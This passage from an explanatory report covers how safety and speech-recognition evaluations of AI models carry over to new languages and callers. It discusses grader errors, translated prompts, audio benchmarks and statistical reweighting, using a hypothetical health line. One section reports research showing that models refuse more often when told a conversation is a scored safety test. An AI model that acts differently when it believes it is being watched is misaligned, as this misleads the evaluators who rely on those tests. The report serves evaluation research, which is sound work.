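The amount of training data does not explain this order, since Japanese and French have far more of it than Kiswahili, which is not among the six. Most often, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested legal advice. The grader accepted this as factual, but the human grader thought it helped the user go ahead with the test. Reasonable people could differ over that answer, and some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

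The effect of such errors depends on their direction. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate *m* is then

m = s × u + f × (1 − u)

The following figures are invented.

| | Truly unsafe (*u*) | Caught (*s*) | Wrongly flagged (*f*) | Measured (*m*) | Grader and people disagree |
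|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| **Vietnamese** | 20% | 55% | 2% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| **Polish** | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 10.0% |

The assistant is twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Vietnamese as in English, but the grader misses nearly half of the unsafe Vietnamese answers, so the two languages look almost the same. The assistant is equally safe in Polish and English, but it looks much less safe in Polish because the grader marks some safe answers as unsafe. The grader disagrees with people about equally often in Vietnamese and Polish, so the operator can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the measured unsafe rate is too low or too high.

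If she knows *s* and *f* for a language, she can correct the measured rate:

u = (m − f) / (s − f)

For Vietnamese this gives (12.6 − 2) / (55 − 2), or 20 percent. To estimate *s* and *f*, she needs speakers of the language to grade a sample of the same answers. The sample must contain enough unsafe answers, because if people grade 200 and only 20 are unsafe, she has only those 20 from which to estimate *s*.

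The formula also shows that errors by Gaikwad's unchecked grader, Llama Guard, could alone have produced the whole gap. This would happen if it wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of safe answers in the five other languages and none in English. Gaikwad suggests reading the measured rates as a lower bound, because safety software does worse when people fully rewrite prompts for local use, but that holds only if the grader rarely flags safe answers.

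Using a second model to check a model grader's refusal labels is not enough. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), two models labeled the same answers in English and five Indian languages as refusals or not. Agreement between their labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance), was at least 0.86 in every language. Native speakers also mostly agreed with the main grader, except in Telugu, where kappa was only 0.56, so the check with a second model had missed a problem that a Telugu speaker found. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements, which suggests that a native speaker could find and fix much of the problem quickly.

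Vij and colleagues report that the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. A grader that checks for a plain "I can't help with that" may mistake a polite refusal for an attempt to help.

### Translated prompts and local prompts

Most multilingual tests start from English prompts, partly because translating is cheap. But translation models have their own safety training and may refuse to translate a harmful request, or soften it. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 978 of 6,820 translations in two of their prompt collections initially failed their checks, some because the model refused and others because of missing parts or the wrong format. Retrying reduced the failures to four. If testers dropped the failed translations instead, they could lose the most harmful prompts and make the tested model look safer in that language.

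Such checks miss some faults. Of the translations that Al Sahili and colleagues audited, 1.2 percent were still in English, so a model's refusal of one of those prompts is evidence only of how it behaves in English. In the joint exercise, translated prompts that kept English names had a milder version of the same problem, because they mixed two languages in a way that local users might not.

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms listed in the original. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which an open-weight OpenAI model, asked in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An English test is unlikely to ask about those products. The health line could face the same problem. Suppose people in the second region use a traditional remedy that is dangerous with blood thinners. Callers would ask about it by its local name, and no translation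 of the first region's questions would include it.

Gaikwad calls this the *threat-model coverage gap* and compares it with drug trials that left out women. Gaikwad argues that more automated testing would not close the gap, because a program that searches a fixed list of harms more thoroughly will still miss any harm not on the list. Fixing problems as users report them helps, but databases of AI incidents draw mainly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to learn of harms to other users. Gaikwad recommends involving people who know the places where the system will be used. UbuntuGuard, a test for African languages, takes this approach, using questions collected from 155 African experts in various fields.

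If an assistant fails on 8 percent of translated questions and 15 percent of questions written by Vietnamese nurses (invented figures), the nurses may have asked harder questions. The operator still needs some locally written prompts, because they reveal harms that translated ones would miss. It also needs some translations, which keep the request the same and so allow a fair comparison between languages.

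She also needs to retest in English if the vendor adapts the assistant to Vietnamese. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that further training on a new language can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training text is harmless.

### Whether models behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave more cautiously than it does with real users. If this effect differs between languages, a comparison between them will be wrong even with perfect translations and graders.

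Garg and colleagues measured how models react when told they are being tested. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They put a short note in the same language before each request. The plainest note said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the most explicit added that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation.

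The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Tests that models recognise would therefore make refusal of harmful requests in the Indian languages look almost 4 points better, relative to English, than it is in ordinary use. The note also raised refusals of harmless requests by 4.4 points in the Indian languages, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent, but by only 1.1 points in English.

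A less obvious note had a smaller effect. Models refused harmful requests 4.6 points more often when the note said a safety team would review the conversation than when it said the company kept records to improve its product. Neither version used the word "test".

The pattern varied by model. Google's Gemma 3 reacted less in the Indian languages than in English, partly because it already refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada. All four models are moderate in size, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it.

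The experiment also doesn't show whether models detect an unannounced test equally well in every language. A model might recognise a well-known English test question but not its Tamil translation. English results would then be more inflated, and the true gap between the languages would be smaller than measured. Garg and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. The operator can reduce the problem by leaving her test calls unannounced and making them resemble real ones in each language.

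### From written requests to spoken ones

Callers will speak to the assistant, so how far written safety tests apply depends on how it processes speech. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, distinguish systems that transcribe speech before passing it to a language model from systems whose model processes the sound itself. In the first kind, written tests still apply to the text the model receives. But transcription may change the request, for example by dropping a "not", and the model cannot tell from the voice whether the caller is a child. A model that processes sound directly can use the voice, but it may respond differently to a spoken request than to the same words in writing.

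In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of models that process audio directly, in English and Chinese. They presented the same requests as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. Refusals of openly harmful requests mostly carried over. The open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused only 82.5 percent of the English requests as text, but 92.1 percent as clear speech. Persistent attempts to persuade the models to comply made refusals much rarer in both text and speech.

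This result may not apply to other models. Aloufi and colleagues found systematic differences between refusals of spoken and written requests in two smaller models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal.

Gemini 3 Pro protected account numbers and passwords less well in speech than in writing. It disclosed them in 24 percent of written cases, 78 percent of cases in clear speech, and 81 percent when the speech varied. On clear English speech, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash identified 98 percent of the secrets as sensitive when asked, but still disclosed 89 percent of them. The scoring counts restating a secret as a failure even when the user asks the model to repeat or check it. A health line that reads a patient number back to the caller to confirm it would need a different rule.

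### Cues that models hear but do not act on

Sometimes the words are harmless and only the voice signals a risk. *VoxSafeBench* includes a child asking how to use a power drill and a person with slurred speech asking how to start a car and drive away. Wang and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned the vocal cue and then warned the speaker or declined to answer. In separate tests, they asked the model to identify the cue and repeated the request with the cue written out, for example as "The speaker is a child." These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent.

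| Cue | Identifies it when asked | Acts on it when heard | Acts on it when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83 | 40 | 85 |
| Child in the background | 85 | 43 | 75 |
| Slurred speech | 93 | 76 | 92 |
| Angry voice | 64 | 16 | 32 |

Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni usually recognised a child's voice but often failed to act on it. Gemini usually responded well when told about the child in writing, but it acted on the voice alone less than half the time. Qwen3-Omni identified the child in 90 percent of cases and acted on it in 0.5 percent. With anger, by contrast, Gemini often responded badly even when the cue was in writing, so it may not have learned what to do. All the models were given a general reminder that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter, so they could do worse without one.

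The health line's operator cannot rely on a test that includes only adult callers with clear speech. She could have separate software detect a child's voice and pass a written note to the assistant, since models respond better to a written cue than to the voice itself. But she would have to test that software on her callers too.

A model can behave differently in another language even when it recognises the risk. In Chinese speech, Gemini 3 Pro recognised personal matters, such as someone's health, as sensitive in 72.5 percent of cases. Yet it disclosed them in 68 percent of comparable requests, against 22 percent in English. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training is mostly in English. They wrote the Chinese and English cases separately to suit each culture, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

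Most of the speech was synthetic. When three adults recorded some of the same scripts, average scores for safety and privacy changed by at most 3.2 points. That is reassuring for the cues they recorded, but those did not include children's voices, slurred speech or accents. Wang and colleagues also removed every synthetic clip on which Whisper had a word error rate above 5 percent, which excluded 9.2 percent of the African English clips, 6.8 percent of the Indian English ones, and between 1.4 and 5.3 percent for the varieties of Chinese. The finding that refusals carry over to speech therefore comes mostly from recordings that software could already transcribe almost perfectly. Many second-language callers on a weak mobile connection will be harder to transcribe, and the operator would have to test recordings of some of them to find out whether the assistant still declines.

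## Deciding which evidence carries over

Repeating every test in the second region would be slow and expensive, and the operator would learn nothing from some of the repeats. She needs to know which results from the first region she can keep, perhaps after some arithmetic, and which she has to measure again.

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out a theory for such decisions in medicine and the social sciences. They call a result *transportable* if researchers can calculate what it would be in a new population using only the original experiment and non-experimental observations of the new population.

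Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles that assigns a treatment at random and measures the outcome in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, the result for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is an age group, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The star marks New York. The trial gives the result for each age group and a census gives the ages, so nobody in New York has to join a trial. On the health line, do(x) means running version 4 of the software on a call, and y is a critical error that nobody catches.

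### Drawing the causes of an error

The right formula for carrying evidence over depends on why the populations differ, so Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal diagram.

1. She writes down everything that affects whether a message ends with an uncaught critical error, and draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects.
2. She puts a small square next to each item that might work differently in the second region. Pearl and Bareinboim call the result a *selection diagram*. Leaving out a square means assuming that the item works the same way in both regions.
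3. She follows the arrows from each square. If they lead to the error, she has to measure something in the second region, either the marked item itself or something between it and the error.

Here is the health line's diagram as a table.

| Cause | What it affects | Might it differ in the second region? | What to measure there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers' accents | Word errors | Yes | Each group's share of callers |
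| Phone connection | Word errors | Yes, if reception is worse | Error rates on local connections |
| Software version | Word errors | No, if the vendor keeps version 4 | Nothing |
| Street and medicine names | Whether a word error is critical | Yes | Errors on local names |
| Nurses' checking | Whether anyone catches the error | Yes, if other nurses take the calls | The share of errors they catch |

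The diagram can save the operator work because she only has to replace the parts that differ. Suppose only the nurses differ. In the earlier invented example, 47.8 percent of second-language callers' messages contained a critical error and staff caught 70 percent of those, so 14.3 percent of messages still had an uncaught error. If the new nurses speak Vietnamese and catch 85 percent, that rate falls to 47.8 × 0.15, or 7.2 percent. The operator could measure how many errors the new nurses catch by giving them old messages with known errors, without testing the software again.

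If every item has a square, the two populations have nothing in common that she can rely on, and she has to measure the error rate from scratch. For diagrams between these extremes, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists, though the formula is reliable only if the diagram is accurate.

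### Reweighting the old results

Suppose the operator decides that the mix of callers is the only difference. The formula then becomes

new rate = Σ (rate in group) × (new share of group)

This is *reweighting*, the same arithmetic health statisticians use to adjust death rates for age. It is correct if the rate within each group is the same in both regions. In the diagram, this requires every path from a square to the error to pass through the caller's group.

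In the following invented case, the vendor tests 1,000 messages from the first region, each with four critical words, and counts the uncaught errors. The group rates are rounded from the earlier example. Callers with a strong local accent have the middle rate because the software handles their speech poorly but the nurses understand them well. Second-language speakers left only 5 percent of these messages, although they make 10 percent of calls.

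| Callers | Uncaught errors | Share, first region | Share, second region | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First language, near-standard accent** | 2% | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| **First language, strong local accent** | 5% | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| **Second language** | 14% | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The overall rates are:

- First region: 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 14 = 3.05 percent
- Second region: 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.50 × 14 = 8.9 percent

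The rate almost triples, though the software and the nurses perform exactly as before with each kind of caller.

The new figure is much less certain than the old one. Each group's weight is its new share divided by its old share, so one message from a second-language caller now counts as much as 40 from callers with a near-standard accent. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an *effective sample size*:

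(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Over all 1,000 messages, the weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 150 × 2 + 50 × 10 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.0625 + 150 × 4 + 50 × 100 = 5,650. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 5,650, or about 177. The 8.9 percent estimate is roughly as precise as one from 177 messages recorded in the second region.

Even 177 is a little too high, because the formula applies the same variability to every group. Results vary more between messages from second-language callers, and accounting for this lowers the figure to about 130. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 messages in that group, 7 of which had an uncaught error. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 6 to 27 percent in the group, which would put the overall rate between about 5 and 15 percent.

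Statisticians often shrink or cap large weights to make such estimates more stable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between lower variance and a weaker correction, and *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a cap for the same purpose. If the operator capped the weights at 5, the effective sample size would rise to 296, but the estimate would fall to 7.2 percent. The cap moves the estimate back towards the first region, where callers are easier to transcribe, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim.

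### Choosing the groups

Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as an example of a misleading way to group people. In their example, researchers in Los Angeles recorded people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. Skills in New York turn out to differ. If New Yorkers learn earlier and the two cities have the same ages, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs an adjustment for age. The researchers can't tell which explanation is true from data on skill, treatment and outcome. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind won't help decide between them.

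The operator could make this mistake if she sorted callers by whether they speak another language at home. Perhaps half the callers in the second region do, but most of them grew up there and have the local accent. The rate for that half would be about 5 percent instead of 14, and the overall rate would be 0.4 + 1.5 + 2.5, or 4.4 percent. Reweighting by home language would give her 8.9 percent, about twice the true figure.

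Grouping can also fail if the software affects who belongs to each group. Suppose she groups calls by whether the caller had to repeat a dose. Callers repeat themselves more when the software misrecognizes their speech, so she can't weight the groups by their shares of calls from before the second region had the software. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives a medical counterpart, in which the treatment changes a marker of disease. The weights must then reflect how common each level of the marker is among people in the new population who get the treatment.

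### When the rate within a group changes

Now suppose phone lines in the second region are noisier, which raises the rate for second-language callers from 14 to 20 percent. The true overall rate is then 0.4 + 1.5 + 10, or 11.9 percent. Reweighting still gives 8.9 percent, and a larger test in the first region would only make that estimate more precise, because none of the calls there have the added noise.

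Reweighting can do worse than making no adjustment. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on a program that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They scored the program with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the program misses customers who leave or raises false alarms. They then changed the data in two ways and estimated the new score without looking at the outcomes.

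| What the researchers changed | Average error, assuming no change | Average error, reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Database fault that records half the customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With the database fault, reweighting treated the wrongly recorded customers as if they had really stopped listening, so it overestimated how many would leave. The excellent result for the change of mix is a best case, because the researchers created the new population by resampling the old one, which gave the rates within groups little chance to change.

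Results from real populations are less encouraging. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses from psychology and related fields. They took the result from one site, adjusted it for a second site's mix of characteristics such as age, gender and education, and calculated a range meant to contain the second site's result 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained it less often than that. The adjusted ranges sometimes did worse than ranges calculated without adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

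More hopefully, Jin and colleagues also found that when they put both kinds of change on a standard scale, the hidden change within groups was usually smaller than the visible change in the mix. An operator may still not be able to use the visible change as a limit on the hidden one, because these sites were all trying to follow the same procedure. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may fail when recruitment changes, for example from students to middle-aged people. A jump from 5 to 50 percent second-language callers looks more like that case.

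Adjustment often falls short because its main requirement is hard to meet. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) point out that the groups have to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. They think this will often be implausible outside special cases, such as a sample that researchers drew unevenly in a way they fully understand. The health line's three groups, for example, don't account for phone lines, street names or nurses.

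### Groups that nobody tested

If the first region's test included nobody from a group, the operator has no rate to reweight, and the group's weight would be its new share divided by zero. Suppose a fifth of the second-language callers in the second region, or 10 percent of all callers there, mix English and Vietnamese within a sentence, and no caller in the test did so. The other groups contribute 0.4 + 1.5 + 5.6, or 7.5 percentage points. The untested callers could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 7.5 and 17.5 percent, and the first region's data cannot narrow that range.

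She could easily count these callers as ordinary second-language speakers and overlook the problem. She would then calculate 8.9 percent without noticing that she had assumed mixing languages makes no difference.

A group may also be missing from the data even though its label appears there. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that how well people speak English can affect both whether they drop out of an AI evaluation and how they rate the system. If the volunteers with the weakest English give up halfway through a test of the health line, the remaining "second-language speakers" will be the more fluent ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that a system can do much worse for people whose outcomes nobody recorded, even when the population seems to have changed only slightly. On the health line, these people would include callers who hang up before leaving a message.

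### What each kind of evidence depends on

The operator's file will contain other evidence besides error rates. This table lists the usual kinds and what must stay the same for each to hold, starting with those that require the most to stay the same.

| Evidence | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Clean result | The mix of callers and the rate in each group, including groups with few test cases |
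| Average score | The mix of callers and the rate in each group |
| Per-group scores | The rate in each group |
| Stress test | How much the disturbance harms each group |
| Ranking of systems | Which system does better |
| Failure found | The cause of the failure |
| Hard limit on actions | The program and its settings |

A clean result, meaning testers saw no failures, sets an upper limit on the failure rate for the tested mix. Reweighting can't help here, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. If testers found no failures in 200 messages from the first region, only about ten of those messages would have come from second-language callers, and a group with a 14 percent failure rate would have no failures in ten messages more than one time in five. For example, the small Llama model in the earlier translation experiment had a clean result in English that did not hold for the same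 requests in other languages.

A model's average score can stay nearly the same while its scores on individual questions change. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to the questions in standard tests of language models. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than 1 point, but the scores on individual questions changed by nearly 7 points on average, with gains and losses largely cancelling out. Users who mostly ask the kinds of questions on which scores fell would notice a decline. An average therefore supports little beyond a claim about the tested mix of questions. The operator should ask the vendor for the result of each call and the caller's group so that she can calculate an average for her own callers.

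Scores measured separately for each group still apply when only the proportions of the groups change. Whether they apply after other changes depends on how closely the group label tracks the cause of the differences. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of codeine, a painkiller whose side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because the two populations have different variants of a gene that affects how the body processes it. Results for each gene variant might carry over when results for each nationality do not. Speech researchers have no comparable gene to test for, and the high error rates for Black speakers elsewhere in the United States did not carry over to Black speakers from Rochester.

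In a stress test, engineers add noise to recordings or use synthetic voices to imitate accents. This can show that a system is sensitive to a disturbance, but the size of the effect depends on the people in the recordings. Leest and colleagues point out that the same fault can be harmless in one population and damaging in another. In one of the earlier experiments, noise clearly hurt recognition of Indian-accented speakers but did not measurably hurt recognition of Canadians. The vendor should therefore add noise to the 50 second-language messages, even though the other 950 are easier to get. Someone also has to compare the simulated noise with real calls from the second region, because simulating the wrong noise provides little evidence about any group.

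#### Rankings and comparisons

A ranking of two systems carries over more easily than an error rate, because the better system only has to stay ahead. But a change in the mix of groups can reverse the ranking, even if each system's error rate within each group stays the same. Suppose a rival product has uncaught error rates of 1, 4 and 20 percent in the three groups, compared with 2, 5 and 14 percent for the current software. The rival has the lower overall rate only if the third group makes up less than one seventh of the population.

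| | Current software | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **First region** | 3.05% | 2.4% |
| **Second region** | 8.9% | 11.4% |

The rival wins in the first region because it is slightly better for the callers who dominate there. If one product had the lower rate in every group, it would win with any mix of callers, so the operator can trust a ranking more when it holds in each group. The ranking could still reverse if the rates changed. NVIDIA's Canary, for example, led a public leaderboard but did worse than an older version of Whisper on one Ugandan accent.

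The measured effect of a change can sometimes carry over to another population even when the underlying rates do not. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Another country may have more heart disease for unmeasured reasons, so the trial's rates would be wrong there, but it may still be reasonable to expect homeopathy to have no effect. Similarly, an update that halves the number of errors in the first region might halve them in the second, whatever the starting rate. The operator would need a reason to believe this, such as a similar improvement in each of the three groups.

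#### Failures already found

One failure is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. Testers elsewhere can then look for the same failure, but they can't assume it will occur at the same rate. For example, a later version of Whisper invented far fewer sentences than the original did from the same recordings, so the original rate was a poor guide to the later version. But newer recognisers also invented text, so this type of failure was worth checking for in other products. The operator should test the second region for every failure found in the first, unless she knows the vendor has removed its cause.

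#### Evidence about the design

Some safeguards don't depend on how well the software understands callers. If the program cannot send an ambulance until a nurse presses a button, that holds for every caller in both regions, and engineers can confirm it by inspecting the program and its settings. But a nurse can still confirm a wrong address, and how often she does so may well differ between regions.

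Reynolds recounts that makers of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the software looks up real legal documents before it writes an answer. The design alone did not justify this claim, because nobody had measured whether it prevented hallucinations. When researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) explains that errors can enter at any step of such a system, from the document search to the writing of the answer.

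Handing difficult calls to a human works only if the software notices that a call is difficult and somebody is free to take it. Suppose the software hands over 2 percent of calls from people with a near-standard accent, 10 percent from those with a strong local accent and 30 percent from second-language callers (invented figures). With the shares from the reweighting example, nurses would take over 4.6 percent of calls in the first region and 18.4 percent in the second. Four times the workload could make their checking worse. Reynolds warns against treating human review as a fixed safety multiplier, because how many errors people catch depends on their workload, the information in front of them and how common errors are.

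Whether evidence carries over also depends on the kind of error. Reynolds constructs a case in which lawyers catch 90 percent of the faults in drafts from several AI systems. The systems with the best test scores mostly leave out an important precedent, which is hard to notice, while the others mostly invent citations, which is easy to notice. The 90 percent average is correct but overstates how much the lawyers' review helps with the systems that have the best scores. A nurse's catch rate from the first region could mislead the operator in the same way if the software makes different mistakes with second-language callers, such as fluent sentences with one wrong number.

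### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

The theory assumes that people know enough to say where two populations might differ, which seems unrealistic for a large AI model. Nobody can list all the features of a voice that lead a speech recogniser to write "fifty" for "fifteen", and if the diagram is wrong, the resulting formula will still look just as exact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks whether an adjustment that makes a language model more honest on one set of prompts would also work on other prompts or models, and notes that researchers who study the inside of AI models have largely not taken up the tools for answering such questions.

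However, the operator doesn't have to draw the inside of the model, because Version 4 is the same program in both regions. Given the same sound, it will produce the same transcript, or the same range of transcripts if it has a random element. As long as the vendor doesn't update it, the model is the item she can most safely leave without a square. Not knowing how the model works makes it harder to choose the groups, because she cannot be sure that accent and phone connection cover everything in the sound that affects errors.

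The operator still makes assumptions if she doesn't draw a diagram. If she quotes the first region's 3.05 percent for the second region, she assumes that the mix and every group's rate are the same in both, which is equivalent to drawing a diagram with no squares. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since an explicit assumption attracts criticism. But the operator needs that criticism. A nurse from the second region who reads "phone lines: no difference" can object that reception there is terrible, which she couldn't do if she saw only a percentage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that each experiment on how AI affects people's work state the people, tasks, setting and AI system it covers, and what further evidence would extend its findings.

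A diagram can still be falsely reassuring, because a missing square looks the same whether somebody checked the item or forgot about it. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition reduces this risk somewhat by requiring a square wherever a difference might exist. An operator who follows that rule strictly will mark almost everything except the software, and the diagram will mainly give her a list of things to measure. It is useful for that, but much weaker as proof that old evidence still holds. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that the choice of assumptions depends on what experts believe about the particular case.

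Someone who can't defend an exact assumption can try a range of them. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) do this with trials of small loans to poor households. They use trials in six countries to predict the loans' effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where interest rates, loan sizes and advertising are different. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the researchers' model has nine terms for differences between countries. Adding households to each trial would not add comparisons between countries. The researchers therefore assume limits on how much each difference can matter, and calculate the highest and lowest effects that fit both the limits and the data.

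Their smallest example is easy to apply to the health line. Suppose the vendor has another client with worse phone lines and less experienced nurses than the first region, and its rate of uncaught errors for second-language callers is 12 points higher. The operator's second region has the bad lines but experienced nurses. She can't tell how much of the 12 points comes from the lines and how much from the nurses. If she assumes that neither can change the rate by more than 10 points, then the lines must add between 2 and 10. In her second region, the rate for second-language callers would then be between 16 and 24 percent, and the overall rate between 9.9 and 13.9 percent, provided the other rates stay the same.

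Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a decision would be justified at every point in such a range. If the operator can accept uncaught errors in 15 percent of these messages, the decision would be justified throughout, leaving aside the uncertainty from the small sample. If her limit is 12 percent, the answer depends on how much harm the phone lines do, and she will have to record some calls in the second region to find out.

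## Running a test on the new population

To test whether version 4 stays within the limit of 12 percent of calls with an uncaught critical error, the operator needs recordings from the second region. Nurses there already take calls without the software, so she can record these calls with the callers' consent and run version 4 on the recordings before anyone relies on its transcripts.

She will soon have thousands of recordings, but a person has to listen to each one to check its transcript. According to *Multilingual Word Error Rate Estimation* (2023), a reliable word error rate (WER) typically takes at least two hours of manually transcribed speech, and she needs rates for several groups of callers. She can first use software to find the groups whose transcripts look worst.

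### Screening calls that nobody has checked

One method is to run a second recogniser on the same calls and compare the transcripts. If the two transcripts of a call give different doses, at least one is wrong. With p₁ and p₂ for the shares of doses that the two recognisers get wrong, and D for the share on which they differ,

p₁ + p₂ ≥ D

If the two recognisers differ on 20 percent of doses, at least one of them gets 10 percent or more wrong. The disagreement proves that there are errors, but not which recogniser made them. Even where the two agree, both may have made the same mistake.

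Agreement between models can still be a good guide to where a system does better or worse. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, had three language models guess people's ethnic group, caste or religious sect from their names in eight settings, including four US states, Lebanon and two Indian states. The models were more accurate in settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Only Lebanon and the Indian state of Bihar ranked differently on agreement and accuracy.

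Agreement between models ranked the settings by accuracy more reliably than it estimated the accuracy itself. In Florida, pairs of models agreed on 86 percent of people but were right about only 75 percent, and agreement exceeded accuracy in six of the eight settings. If the same pattern held for speech, the operator could use agreement to decide which callers to test first, but not to estimate an error rate.

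Another method uses the recogniser's confidence in each word. Suppose 97 percent of the words in the first region's transcripts were right. The operator finds the confidence level that 97 percent of those words exceeded, then checks what share of words exceed it in the second region. If 90 percent do, she predicts that 90 percent of the words in the second region's transcripts are right.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such prediction methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared each method's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy. These are the rank correlations for agreement and for the confidence threshold, along with how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

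| Test data | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with artificial damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Photos collected in a different way (STL-10) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (TerraInc) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Portraits of blond men (CelebA) | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

The methods did well on most of the artificially damaged images and worst on groups for which the models had learned a misleading association. For example, most blond people in the training portraits were women, so the models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. The predictions worked again when Yu and colleagues looked at ordinary image categories without such an association. A speech recogniser may be just as confident when it transcribes a Newcastle speaker's "like" as "lake".

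The benchmark contains images and text but no speech. It also ranks many models on one population, whereas the operator wants to compare one recogniser's performance across several groups of callers. Its results are still a reason to distrust a reassuring prediction about a group whose accent was rare in the training data.

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added noise at 29 levels to 400 spoken sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized English version of the speech recognizer Whisper. Whisper's confidence remained fairly accurate on average until the noise was about 5 to 10 decibels louder than the speech. When the noise was at least 5 decibels louder, 11 percent of the pieces of text were wrong even though Whisper had given them a probability of at least 0.7. Even in the mildest noise, a confidence cut-off that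 rejected a quarter of the correct pieces also let through about a quarter of the wrong ones.

Developers can train a separate model to give better confidence scores. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), such a model reduced the largest gap between a word's confidence score and its actual accuracy from 47 to 12 percentage points. But the model was trained on 20,000 recordings from the population in question, and an operator with that many checked recordings wouldn't need to screen.

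Some software estimates the WER directly. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict the number of word errors in a transcript from two measurements. The first is how closely the transcript's meaning matches the sound, according to a model that represents both as lists of numbers. The second is how much the transcript differs from a strong second recogniser's transcript. They then tested the program on kinds of recordings they had not trained it on.

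On telemedicine consultations, the program estimated a WER of 12.0 percent for the large Whisper model, whose true WER was 18.7 percent. For a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet, it estimated 13.2 percent, and the true rate was 13.5. An operator who relied on these estimates would have chosen Whisper, which was 5 points worse. On accented speeches from the European Parliament, the program estimated 12.1 percent for Canary, and the true rate was 23.2. On air traffic control recordings, it instead overestimated Whisper's WER by 9 points.

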